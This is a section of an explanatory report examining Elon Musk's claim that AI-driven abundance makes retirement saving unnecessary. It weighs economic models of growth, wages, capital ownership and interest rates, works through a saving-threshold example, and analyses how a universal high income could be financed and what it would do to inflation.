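Baron had a large financial interest in Musk's company SpaceX, so he was not a neutral interviewer. *Billionaire Ron Baron's Baron Capital* (Beren, 2026) reports that his firm, Baron Capital, held 145.2 million SpaceX shares on 30 September 2026. They made up 36.6% of a reported $59.79 billion portfolio of 337 positions. At that day's closing price of $150.86, the shares were worth about $21.9 billion. By 4 December the price had fallen to $132.01, which would reduce the value of the same number of shares by about $2.7 billion.

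The filing covers accounts Baron's firm manages for clients, so most of this money is not his own. But a fund manager's income and reputation depend on how client accounts perform. When Baron introduced Musk in 2025, he said that nobody had changed "our lives" more, especially financially, according to the Singju Post (2025) transcript.

The stake is also increasingly a bet on AI. Beren reports that SpaceX's Super Intelligence division brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than half of the company's revenue and over nine times as much as a year earlier. SpaceX and Tesla, in which Baron has long invested, have each set up a committee to consider a merger between them. If investors believe Musk's forecast of abundance, the shares Baron holds for his clients are likely to be worth more.

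This doesn't make the forecast wrong, and Baron had asked a good question in 2025 about who would get what. But the November talk did little to test Musk's views. His answers to Zanny Minton Beddoes in July are more useful because she challenged him on inflation and on who would lose out.

Musk's conduct also suggests that shares might still be worth having. InternetUA reports that he has promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States, though it is not known whether he will keep the promise. At the September closing price, each share would have been worth about $151. Dalio had pledged $250 a child, and Musk had told him that nobody would need the money.

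### Errors in the press accounts

Some reports give the wrong dates for Musk's podcast appearances. VnExpress dates his conversation with Peter Diamandis about falling prices to June, but its description matches their March conversation, from which Diamandis posted a clip in June. Dellinger says Musk gave his retirement advice "earlier this year", which is when the Moonshots episode was released, but it was recorded the previous December. The publication dates might therefore give the false impression that Musk repeated his advice in the new year after thinking it over.

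*Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) misreports Musk's timeline in a way that could cost readers money. It says he advised people not to worry about accumulating retirement savings "over the next 10 or 20 years" and gave no date for when savings would become unnecessary. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk gives 10 or 20 years as the time when savings would become unnecessary. Pavithran's version sounds like permission to pause saving and resume later, but a young worker who did that would lose the years in which money has longest to grow. The article does report the condition Musk attached, which many others omit, and plainly tells readers not to stop saving.

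*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Musk's prediction to Kamath that work will be optional in less than 20 years and runs it together with his reply to Dalio about the end of poverty. Readers could easily conclude that Musk promised an end to poverty within 20 years, but that reply contained no date.

### The four statements compared

| Statement | Time horizon | Condition | Mechanism | Advice on saving |
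|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Dalio, 17 December 2025 | None | None | Universal high income | "No need" to save |
| Moonshots, released 6 January 2026 | 10 or 20 years | If their predictions are true | Falling prices, perhaps cheques | Don't worry about it |
| Post on X, 29 October 2026 | "Distant future" | None | Superintelligent abundance | "Pointless" |
| Baron interview, 6 November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Superintelligence, robots, extremely high incomes | None reported |

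In the table, Musk's qualifications disappear between January and October, and the format of his statements explains this better than growing confidence does. Both unconditional statements are short replies on X, while the one with a date and a condition comes from a conversation of nearly three hours in which his hosts kept asking questions. When he spoke at length in 2026, he continued to hedge, as he did with his 80% estimate in March. The interviews are therefore better evidence than the posts of how sure he is.

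His vocabulary did change during the autumn, from "AI" to "superintelligence" and from a universal high income to an "extremely high" one. The October post mentions abundance but no income, so it gives even less detail than the reply to Dalio did about how a retired person would pay for anything. iProUP also complains that Musk did not explain how the abundance would reach households.

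## Economic theory: whether expected abundance removes the reason to save

Musk has never laid out his advice as a formal argument, but his statements supply the steps of one:

1. AI and robots will raise output enormously.
2. They will do so before today's savers retire.
3. Everyone will receive a share of that output, including people who neither work nor own anything.
4. The share will cover what retired people need.

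If all four steps hold, money saved today will buy little that its owner would not have had anyway, so saving it is a waste. Musk has argued at length for the first two steps and hardly at all for the other two. The fourth also depends on a broad definition of "need". If the payment covers food, rent and care but not a flat near the grandchildren, savings would still be useful.

### The case for saving less

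The advice has a respectable basis in economics. An extra dollar does more for people when they are poor than when they are rich, so they gain by moving money from their richer years to their poorer ones. Economists call this consumption smoothing, and it is the usual explanation of why people save for retirement. If people will be richer in retirement than during their working years, the same reasoning implies that they should save less.

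Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year, expects a pension of $25,000, and will spend as many years retired as working. Ignoring interest, they can spend $42,500 a year throughout work and retirement by saving $17,500 a year while they work. If a universal high income of $150,000 replaced the pension, spending the same amount every year would mean spending $105,000, and the worker would want to borrow $45,000 a year instead of saving. No bank would lend against an income that no government has promised, but the worker could stop saving. Someone certain of all four premises would be making a mistake by giving up holidays at 40 to be slightly richer at 70.

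For a whole economy, the same logic gives an equation known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, θ is their aversion to uneven consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use an example with ρ at 1% and θ at 1. Growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have now. Growth of 30%, their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%. Growth of 26% a year, as in Musk's March forecast, would give 27%, or 53% if θ is 2.

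### The return on saving

Interest rates rise in this model because people who expect to be rich want to borrow more and save less. They can't all borrow from one another, so the rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. Faster growth therefore weakens the reason to save but also raises the return on saving. In ten years, $1,000 grows to about $10,900 at 27% a year, compared with about $1,220 at 2%.

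Which effect matters more to a saver depends on whether they share in the growth. The equation describes people whose own spending grows at the rate g. For them, the high return only just makes up for the lower value of extra money once they are richer. A worker who expects to be left out can earn the same high return but does not expect to be richer later, and so has more reason to save than before. The smoothing argument therefore applies only to people for whom the third premise, that everyone gets a share, holds.

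The risk of extinction raises ρ, because people who may not be alive next year have less reason to wait. A 1% yearly chance of human extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. Chow and colleagues conclude that real rates should be high if investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe. An Advisor Perspectives (2026) columnist concedes that a catastrophe would also make retirement saving pointless, but doubts that Musk had this in mind and says the possibility should not dictate anyone's retirement strategy.

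Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. Using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates were higher where and when people expected faster growth. But in the original online version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. The puzzle was still open in March 2026, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), which covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

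Bond yields around the release of new AI models give Musk's claims even less support. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. The simplest version of the theory predicts that yields would rise. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the fall as a sign that investors had come to expect less growth, or to think extinction or a world without scarcity less likely. However, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models.

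Low yields could also mean that investors expect great change and are afraid of it. When growth is uncertain, the equation gains a term:

r = ρ + θg − ½θ²Var

Var is the variance of growth. With ρ at 1%, θ at 2 and average growth of 5%, the real rate is 11% if growth is certain. If growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate is only 3%, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi did not find that changes in this kind of uncertainty explained their results in 2025, but the example shows that interest rates can be low even when people expect a large boom.

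Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models that give opposite predictions for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that the prospect of transformative AI could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%, against about 3% without competition for wealth. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields are therefore weak evidence about whether Musk is right. The second result matters more to savers because it suggests that cash and government bonds could earn almost nothing during an AI boom while shares did extremely well.

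### Income from work and income from ownership

Most people save out of wages, and wages could fall while the economy booms. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the easier tasks first. This reduces the demand for workers, but a growing stock of machines also makes the remaining human work more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

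They simulate four futures. When automation continues at its traditional pace, wages rise and output grows about 2% a year. When machines can do every task within 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth future, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks stay difficult for machines, and wages start growing again around the ninth year. Their starting values imply that full automation cuts the wage from about 1.40 to 0.50 in the model's units, a fall of nearly two-thirds in an economy that doubles in size roughly every four years.

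The 20-year scenario fits Musk's timetable well and confirms his first two premises, but it leaves the third open. Korinek and Suh's model contains a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so its growing income from capital makes up for the lost wages. Real households own unequal amounts of capital. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, reports that 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022, and that the poorer half of households owned about 1% of publicly traded shares in 2023.

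*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less gloomy about pay. It assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. Each person then earns what it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Because computing power grows without limit and the number of people doesn't, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Yet total wages never fall below their pre-AI level, because workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy has to value their work at least that highly.

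The guarantee covers total wages, so particular workers can still suffer large losses. It also weakens if people and AI compete for land or energy. Restrepo's model leaves out ordinary machinery. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse is exactly what a person would produce without machines, so the two results are more similar than they appear. Even if Restrepo is completely right, a worker in 2050 who earned today's pay would have the same problem financing retirement as a worker today. He suggests a universal income, or public ownership of computing power with the returns shared out, either of which would supply the third premise missing from Musk's argument.

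Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, reach the opposite conclusion from Musk about saving. They argue that machines have so far needed people to operate them, so each additional machine has been worth less than the last and has made workers more valuable. Once robots can operate and build other robots, that limit disappears and nearly all income goes to owners. Young people today catch up with older ones by investing part of their wages. When wages are a tiny part of income, they can no longer catch up this way, and what people own at the time of the transition largely determines what they and their heirs will have. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about their future share to "start accumulating capital as early as possible."

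They acknowledge that this advice concerns a person's wealth relative to others. Someone who only wants a comfortable old age may not mind if others are vastly richer. They also doubt that ordinary savings would be enough to keep up. They think automation would add little to the value of property, mainly people's own homes, which makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors mostly cannot buy into them. Their example was Musk's xAI, but it has since become part of SpaceX, whose shares anyone has been able to buy since June 2026. A reader commenting on the essay raised a worse possibility, that AI systems will end up owning nearly all capital, in which case neither wages nor savings would protect anyone.

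Albrecht, another economist, thinks they have jumped to an extreme case. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps earning enough to attract new investment however much of it already exists. A shortage of land or energy could stop that. So could better AI, because it makes last year's equipment obsolete and investors need to be paid for the loss. Capital's share might rise from its usual 30–40% to 60% or 70% and then stop.

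This objection supports Musk's case more than it might seem to, because a smaller share of a much larger economy can still be a large amount. If output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and labour's share falls from 65% to 30%, total wages rise more than fourfold, from 65 to 300, and income from capital rises twentyfold, from 35 to 700. Workers without savings would then be much richer than today, and people who owned shares would be richer still. But Albrecht's point is about where the economy could settle, and it doesn't rule out wages falling before then.

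Shares could then serve as a kind of insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents mostly wrote to a Federal Reserve economist's specifications, models a sudden jump in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25% poorer. With the paper's example values, payouts on AI shares would more than triple and payouts on other shares would rise by 20%. The protection is incomplete, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately, and it is expensive, because other investors want it too. A 1% chance of the jump in each period roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares.

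Maresca's 2025 model represents the disagreement about ownership with a single number, λ. When AI takes over all work, households receive control of AI labour in proportion to their wealth at that moment raised to the power λ. If λ is 0, everyone gets an equal amount, as Musk assumes. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth gets twice as much AI labour, and one with no wealth gets none, so people who had followed Musk's advice and saved nothing would fare worst. Maresca assumes this rule without showing that any market or government would produce it, so the model illustrates why the third premise matters without establishing whether it is true. He also notes that the resulting race to save is a form of prisoner's dilemma. Each household gains by saving more than its neighbours, but if all of them do so, nobody gets ahead and everyone has spent less.

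Not saving also creates a collective problem, because savings pay for the machines that would produce the abundance. In Korinek and Suh's model, as long as automation is incomplete, wages rise if the saving rate is above a certain threshold and fall if it is below. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also treats workers' savings as a source of finance for automation. If everyone took Musk's advice, abundance might arrive later and wages might do worse in the meantime. The effect would be small if only ordinary savers took it, since the rich own most of the capital.

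### Whether a small share would be enough

Musk's defenders have two good replies to the argument about ownership. Governments could redistribute the gains, or goods could become so cheap that people could live well on a tiny share of output.

If the boom is as large as Musk expects, redistributing a small share of output could support everyone. With output ten times its present level, dividing one-tenth of it equally would give each person as much as today's entire output per head. Taxes and transfers normally lose some of their value by discouraging work and investment, but Chen's paper argues that explosive growth could leave enough to share even if the transfers were grossly inefficient. Trammell and Patel add that a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work. However, they see a serious obstacle in the fact that owners can move robot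 factories to lower-tax countries more easily than employers can move a workforce.

The arithmetic shows that a government could afford to be generous, but savers have to judge whether their own government would be. Someone who stops saving depends on a political decision that no country has yet made. A person with savings would depend on it less and benefit just as much, unless the government paid less to people with assets.

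Low prices would help people without any new law, but they help less if pay falls too. Varghese, in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, gives the example of a worker in the United Arab Emirates whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams while their pay falls by 400 because they get fewer shifts. The worker would be 300 dirhams worse off, even though everything they buy could be getting cheaper. If competition leads firms to pass on their cost savings in lower prices, customers benefit and shareholders may see little, which is a point against relying on shares as insurance.

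Housing is the usual counterexample to the idea that everything will become cheap. Varghese notes that robots might build flats cheaply, but the rent near a school or workplace depends on how many people want to live there. Trammell and Patel think living near other people will become less valuable, and the very rich will bid for beautiful beaches and ignore ordinary houses around Kansas City. They may be right about places where jobs make housing expensive, but retired people usually choose a home for other reasons.

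People's wants may also grow. Chow and colleagues describe two cases in which becoming richer doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. Either people care mainly about how much they have compared with others, or new products worth paying for keep appearing. An effective treatment for ageing would be one such product, and it is more likely if Musk's forecasts about medicine are right. A retired person whose income covered everything on sale in 2026 might badly want more money for something invented in 2045.

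### One worker's decision

People can decide whether to save without being sure whether Musk is right. For example, a worker might earn $60,000 a year, have 25 years until retirement, and expect to draw a public pension of $25,000 a year for 25 years after that. They can save $6,000 a year or nothing. At a real return of 5%, the savings would reach about $286,000 by retirement, and withdrawing 4% of that sum each year would add $11,455 to the annual pension.

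A simple version of the problem has only two possible futures: either retirement is much like today's, or abundance has arrived by then and the savings are worthless. It leaves out taxes and impatience, and well-being is measured by the natural logarithm of spending (θ = 1), so a 10% rise in spending is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one.

Saving reduces the worker's spending from $60,000 to $54,000, at a cost of ln(60/54), or 0.105, in each working year. In an ordinary retirement it raises spending from $25,000 to $36,455, a gain of ln(36,455/25,000), or 0.377, in each retired year. The two periods are equally long, so if p is the probability of abundance, saving pays when:

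(1 − p) × 0.377 > 0.105

This is true if p is below about 72%. The threshold is high because saving cuts the worker's spending by 10% in good years and raises it by 46% in lean ones. Seven years of ordinary retirement are enough to make up for all 25 years of saving. So if abundance arrived more than seven years after this worker retired, saving would have been the right choice even though the forecast came true.

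Musk has put the chance of a great future at 80%, above the 72% threshold in this example. If he meant that all four premises would come true before the worker retired, his advice would follow from his estimate. But for the four premises together to reach 72%, each would have to be about 92% likely, given that the earlier ones were true.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change. Each row below alters one of them and keeps the rest.

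| Change to the example | Saving pays if abundance is less likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Real return of 2% | 61% |
| Real return of 0% | 51% |
| Impatience of 2% a year | 54% |
| Pension of $40,000 | 58% |
| Pension of $19,500 | 77% |
| Stronger aversion to uneven spending (θ = 2) | 85% |
| Employer adds 50 cents per dollar saved | 80% |
| Worker spends the savings down over 25 years, still earning 5% | 82% |
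| Abundance pays $250,000 a year and savings keep their value | 82% |
| Abundance comes after 15 years and the worker then stops saving | 81% |

A zero return and impatience change the threshold most, followed by a bigger pension and a higher θ. A 2% return with 2% impatience lowers the threshold to about 36%, so Musk's advice looks reasonable to someone who gives his forecast a 50% chance. Setting θ at 2 and assuming the saver spends down the savings raises the threshold to about 90%. The $19,500 pension allows for the 22% cut that the Social Security Trustees project.

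The return on savings is also linked to whether the forecast of abundance comes true. Advisor Perspectives describes a future in which AI proves useful but disappointing, the data centres don't pay for themselves, and the stock market falls and takes years to recover. Tax revenue would also fall, putting pressure on public pensions. Without abundance, the worker would need the savings, but they may have earned much less than 5%. Low returns would lower the threshold, while a smaller pension would raise it. Holding a broad mix of investments would reduce the risk of low returns.

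The assumption that there are only two futures matters most. Suppose that in a third, AI replaces most workers but nobody sends them a universal high income. The worker's pension falls by half because the government collects less tax on wages, and their shares pay out twice as much. Savings would then raise their spending from $12,500 to about $35,400 a year, a gain of 1.04, nearly three times the gain in an ordinary retirement. A 10% chance of this outcome would almost justify saving the whole $6,000 a year, even if the other 90% were abundance.

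Value Research's *How to save for Musk's utopia* makes a similar argument without the numbers. It says that people would lose almost nothing by saving unnecessarily, while wrongly failing to save would be ruinous. Its author runs an investment-advice business and warns readers to be suspicious for that reason. The second mistake is certainly worse, but the first also does some harm, because the worker in the example gives up $150,000 of spending over 25 years, some of it perhaps when their children are young.

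Saving part of the $6,000 can also be better than saving all of it or nothing. In the basic example, the first dollar is worth saving until abundance is about 78% likely, but the last dollar is worth saving only up to 65%. At 72%, saving $6,000 and saving nothing are equally good, and saving about $2,900 a year is better than both.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?* (Denkenberger, 2025) proposes a simple rule for finding a middle course. People should estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* arrive before they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The example supports this rule at moderate probabilities. With no chance of abundance, the best amount to save is about $23,450 a year, which is unrealistically high because the worker has no impatience, children or mortgage. At a 50% chance, the best amount is about $11,270, or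 48% as much, almost exactly the 50% that the rule recommends. At a 72% chance, the rule is too cautious because it recommends saving 28% of the original amount, when the best amount is about 12%.

Denkenberger makes exceptions for people whose employers match their savings generously and for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon. Someone who loses their income at 50 needs money before retirement, but only 55% of American adults have set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, according to a Federal Reserve survey cited by Fortune.

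Uncertainty about timing also favours starting to save and reconsidering later. In *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026), households that are unsure how long present conditions will last save more at first, and the extra wealth later helps them keep their spending steady. A worker who saves for ten years and then sees abundance arriving can stop and spend the money, while one who waits ten years and sees no sign of it has to save far more each year to catch up.

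## How universal high income would be paid for, and whether prices would fall

Musk's advice to savers fails unless people who own nothing also get a share of what AI and robots produce. To give them one, he proposed in April 2026 that the Treasury send everybody money. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that he repeated the proposal in June and argued that AI and robotics could prevent inflation. He has named no tax to fund the payments, so they would presumably be made with newly created money.

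The Treasury cannot create that money on its own. Congress has to authorise the spending, and the Treasury covers it with taxes and borrowing. The government could pay for the cheques with new money only if the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, created dollars and used them to buy government debt.

### Money, output and prices

The claim that output can outrun new money is an application of the quantity theory of money, which economists write as:

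MV = PY

M is the amount of money, V is the number of times a year each dollar pays for newly made goods and services, P is the price level and Y is output. Milton Friedman, the theory's best-known champion, held that inflation happens only when money grows faster than output. Musk is relying on the reverse, that prices fall when output grows faster than money.

Suppose V stays the same. If the government doubles the money supply while output rises by 20%, prices rise by about 67% (2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67). Output would also have to double to keep prices steady. If output rose tenfold while the money supply doubled, prices would fall by 80%. Musk is therefore right that enough growth could keep a large increase in the money supply from raising prices.

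Musk's claim that prices must fall is weaker. His reason, quoted in Fortune (2025), is that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output. Yet he told Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist that the government can create money in a database. It can do that faster than robots can increase output. Falling prices would be a policy choice, because the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and could issue enough money in a boom to keep prices rising gently.

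That suggests a better version of Musk's plan, in which the government creates only as much money as growth can absorb. The US money supply, counting cash, bank deposits and similar holdings, is about $23 trillion. If output grew by 26% a year, as in Musk's forecast of a tenfold rise in a decade, the government could add about $6 trillion in the first year without raising prices. That is $22,000 for each of some 270 million American adults. The payment would grow with the economy and pass $60,000 in the sixth year. At ordinary growth of 2.5% a year, each adult would get about $2,100 a year, or $180 a month.

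The formula is only a rough guide, because V changes. Between February 2020 and February 2022, which included the pandemic cheques, the US money supply grew by about 40% and output by about 3%. Had V stayed constant, prices would have risen by about 35%. By early 2023 they had risen by about 16%, partly because people held on to much of the money. Such episodes help to explain why the theory has fallen out of favour with economists, though few of them think governments can hand out unlimited money without consequences.

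Deflation would also make some savings more valuable. If prices fell by 80%, $10,000 in a bank account would buy what $50,000 buys today. Borrowers would suffer because their debts would stay the same in dollars while prices, and perhaps their pay, fell.

The largest borrower is the federal government. Under the formula, Musk's claim that AI will solve the government's debt problem conflicts with his forecast of deflation. PY is GDP measured in dollars. If M and V don't change, neither does PY, however much the robots make, and a debt of $40 trillion stays the same size relative to GDP. Growth shrinks the debt relative to GDP only if new money keeps prices from falling as fast as output rises. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted a "forever deflationary world" in which GDP might plummet, according to Fortune (2026). Dollar debts would be much harder to repay in that world.

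### What it would cost

Musk has named no amount, but paying 270 million adults $60,000 a year, close to what a typical full-time American worker earns, would cost $16.2 trillion a year. That is about half of US GDP of roughly $32 trillion, and 2.3 times the $7 trillion that the federal government spent in fiscal 2025, according to Barrington. Even if Congress abolished all its other spending, including Social Security, Medicare and the armed forces, it would still be more than $9 trillion short.

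| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost | Share of today's GDP | Share if output were ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| $60,000 | $16.2 trillion | 51% | 5% |
| $150,000 | $40.5 trillion | 127% | 13% |

The last column, in today's prices, shows why Musk can treat the cost as a minor issue. After tenfold growth, a payment that is now impossible would take a smaller share of the economy than Social Security does today (about 5%). Before that growth, no financing method could cover the $150,000 version, because the country doesn't produce that much.

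Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist who has campaigned for basic income for decades, thinks the plan needs taxes. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he says the prediction of no inflation could come true but calls it "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He argues that people who receive the payment will buy more, so at some point the government will probably have to get richer people to buy less. A well-aimed tax does that, while new money adds to people's spending power without reducing anyone's.

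Widerquist and Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar have estimated the cost of a much smaller payment. They found that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. That would now be about $850 billion a year. This is the net cost, after most people return some or all of the payment in tax. Sending every adult $16,000, about the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost $4.3 trillion before any of it came back. Musk's plan has no tax to recover the money, so the lower figure doesn't apply to it.

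Otherwise Widerquist agrees with much of what Musk says. He accepts that automation makes a generous payment more affordable each year and that sending people money is the best way to share the gains. He regards "universal high income" as a new name for a good basic income, since he and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs have always argued for the highest level an economy can sustain. But he thinks Musk is wrong to focus on unemployment, which is no higher than in the 1960s despite enormous automation. He sees the problem as low pay, inequality and insecurity, and considers these reasons to start the payments now.

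Other critics reject the payment altogether. Reason accepts that AI will push prices down but disputes the need for the cheques. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, expects AI to create new jobs and doubts that output will grow faster than demand. He wrote that Musk's scheme "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business. A government that borrows in its own currency can always create more of it, so inflation is more likely than bankruptcy, though inflation could hurt people living on the payment about as much.

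### Prices before abundance arrives

Jobs could disappear years before goods become cheap. A company can replace office staff with software in months, but building houses with robots first requires factories, metals, electricity and planning permission. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* reports that some economists expect energy demand, bottlenecks and the cost of the transition to raise prices in the near term, even if AI later lowers some prices.

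Suppose the government began paying $60,000 a year now, entirely in new money, and output began growing at the 26% a year that Musk's forecast implies. With V constant, the formula puts prices 35% higher after one year and 56% higher after three. They would not fall below their starting level until the ninth year. If output grew 2.5% a year instead, prices would be more than six times as high after ten years. In practice, people spend money faster when they expect it to lose value, which would make the early inflation worse.

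In the faster-growing case, a $60,000 payment in the third year would buy only what about $38,500 buys today, and cash savings would have lost more than a third of their value. A person who retired that year would need more savings, preferably in something that keeps up with inflation. The Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, has pledged to contain inflation, and the Fed could raise interest rates to do so, but that would work against the Treasury's payments.

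In a transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk predicts that money won't matter in 2036 but adds, "I guess between now and then you'll need money, sure." Vinod Khosla, an early backer of technology companies, shares much of Musk's optimism but expects a rougher path. He foresees five years of rising productivity and cost-cutting, then a decade of deflation, according to Lichtenberg's *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026).

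### Goods that stay scarce

Even a large fall in average prices would leave some things expensive. A town might have 1,000 flats within walking distance of a hospital and 3,000 retired people who want one. If each of them received $60,000 a year, they could all bid more, but there would still be only 1,000 flats, so rents would rise until 2,000 people gave up. If everyone receives the same payment, people with savings can outbid the rest.

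Robots could add space where land is scarce by building taller blocks. But in many desirable places, planning rules and neighbours' objections limit building more than construction costs do.

Housing takes about a third of what older American households spend. If everything else became free but their housing costs doubled, they would still need two-thirds of their current budget. Widerquist describes a milder version of this in the recent past, when middle-class Americans got more gadgets but found it harder to pay for rent, education and medical care.

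Human attention could become scarcer too. Lichtenberg reports that one critic of the abundance forecast objected that police officers, doctors and nurses would not work "for free". Robots may do much of their work, but some people will want human care. A universal high income would make human carers more expensive, because fewer people would need to work as carers.

People could also use up the payment on new wants. Semafor gives the example of NFTs, digital tokens that buyers once paid large sums for, mainly because each one was unique.

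### People outside the United States

Musk usually promises abundance for everyone in the world, but the cheques he proposes would come from the US government. About 96% of people live outside the United States, and he has not said who would pay them. He also has not said whether the American payment would go to foreign residents or to citizens who retire abroad.

Other governments could issue cheques in their own currencies, but MV = PY applies to each currency separately. If the robots and their output are mostly in the United States and China, a country with neither would get the new money without the new goods. Sanyal's objection is much stronger for such countries. Paying $60,000 a year to every adult on earth would cost about three times the world's present output, so even doubling the world economy would not be enough.

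Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister, said the government was weighing a narrower policy, a basic income to support workers in industries that AI disrupts, according to Rogelberg. It would help people who lose their jobs, without any promise that people could stop saving for old age.

### Giving people shares instead of cheques

Several of Musk's rivals would rather give the public a stake in the AI companies. Rogelberg reports that Altman once supported basic income but told The Atlantic in April 2026 that he now prefers "collective ownership". People with a stake would receive more as the companies grew, without waiting for Congress to raise their payments.

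Altman has suggested a way to pay for a universal high income. As Gardels describes it in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. A levy on companies worth a total of $70 trillion would raise $1.75 trillion a year, or about $6,500 in shares for each American adult. After ten years the fund would own more than a fifth of those companies. Gardels points out that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares today, so this would be a large change in who owns them. The levy would also lower the value of shares that people already hold in their pension accounts.

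OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a vaguer proposal, a public wealth fund that could pay returns directly to citizens. It leaves open where the first money would come from and calls its ideas "early and exploratory". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates the paper to 6 April.

Altman made a more specific offer in July, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). He proposed putting 5% of OpenAI into a US sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives the company's value in June as $850 billion. At that valuation, 5% would be worth about $157 for each American adult and might pay them $6 a year. Even the half that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted would be worth less than $1,600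 each. Stan found no legal mechanism for either Sanders's plan or President Trump's idea of a public stake.

On 18 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would hold 5% of its shares, subject to shareholders' approval. The next day, Musk urged Anthropic to distribute shares directly to the public instead (Nitzberg, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share*). He then promised that every child in the country would get one of his SpaceX shares in 2027, and wrote that this would be "the first of many".

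Musk did promise to give away SpaceX shares, but he has not yet done so. ABC News' *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock* (2026) and CBS News' *Elon Musk says he plans to give a SpaceX share* both link to his post and note that he did not say how he would distribute the shares. ABC News put the cost at nearly $11 billion, or 1.2% of his wealth, based on about 73 million children in the country and a share price of about $150.

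One share would add little to a child's retirement savings. If a $150 share earned 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,600 when a newborn turned 65. A person would need $1.5 million, or 10,000 shares at $150 each, to draw $60,000 a year at the usual 4% withdrawal rate. Giving every American child that many would take 730 billion shares, and SpaceX has only about 13 billion.

### Whether governments would keep paying

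Someone who gives up saving at 30 has to trust every government for the next 60 years or so. Khosla disagrees with Musk mainly on this point. He wrote that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". In a 2024 essay that Lichtenberg quotes, he warns of a dystopia in which "a small elite thrives" and everyone else faces economic instability. He thinks AI differs from earlier technology because it replaces human brainpower instead of amplifying it. He favours a basic income, but does not predict that governments will adopt one. His warning that abundance may not be shared is more credible because he has money in AI and would benefit if people believed in abundance.

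Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies basic income, told Fortune that once the people who gain most from AI know who they are, they may ask why they have to pay for everyone else's problems. People might agree to share the gains now, while nobody knows who will gain most. Her argument favours setting up a public fund early, before its contributors are powerful enough to refuse.

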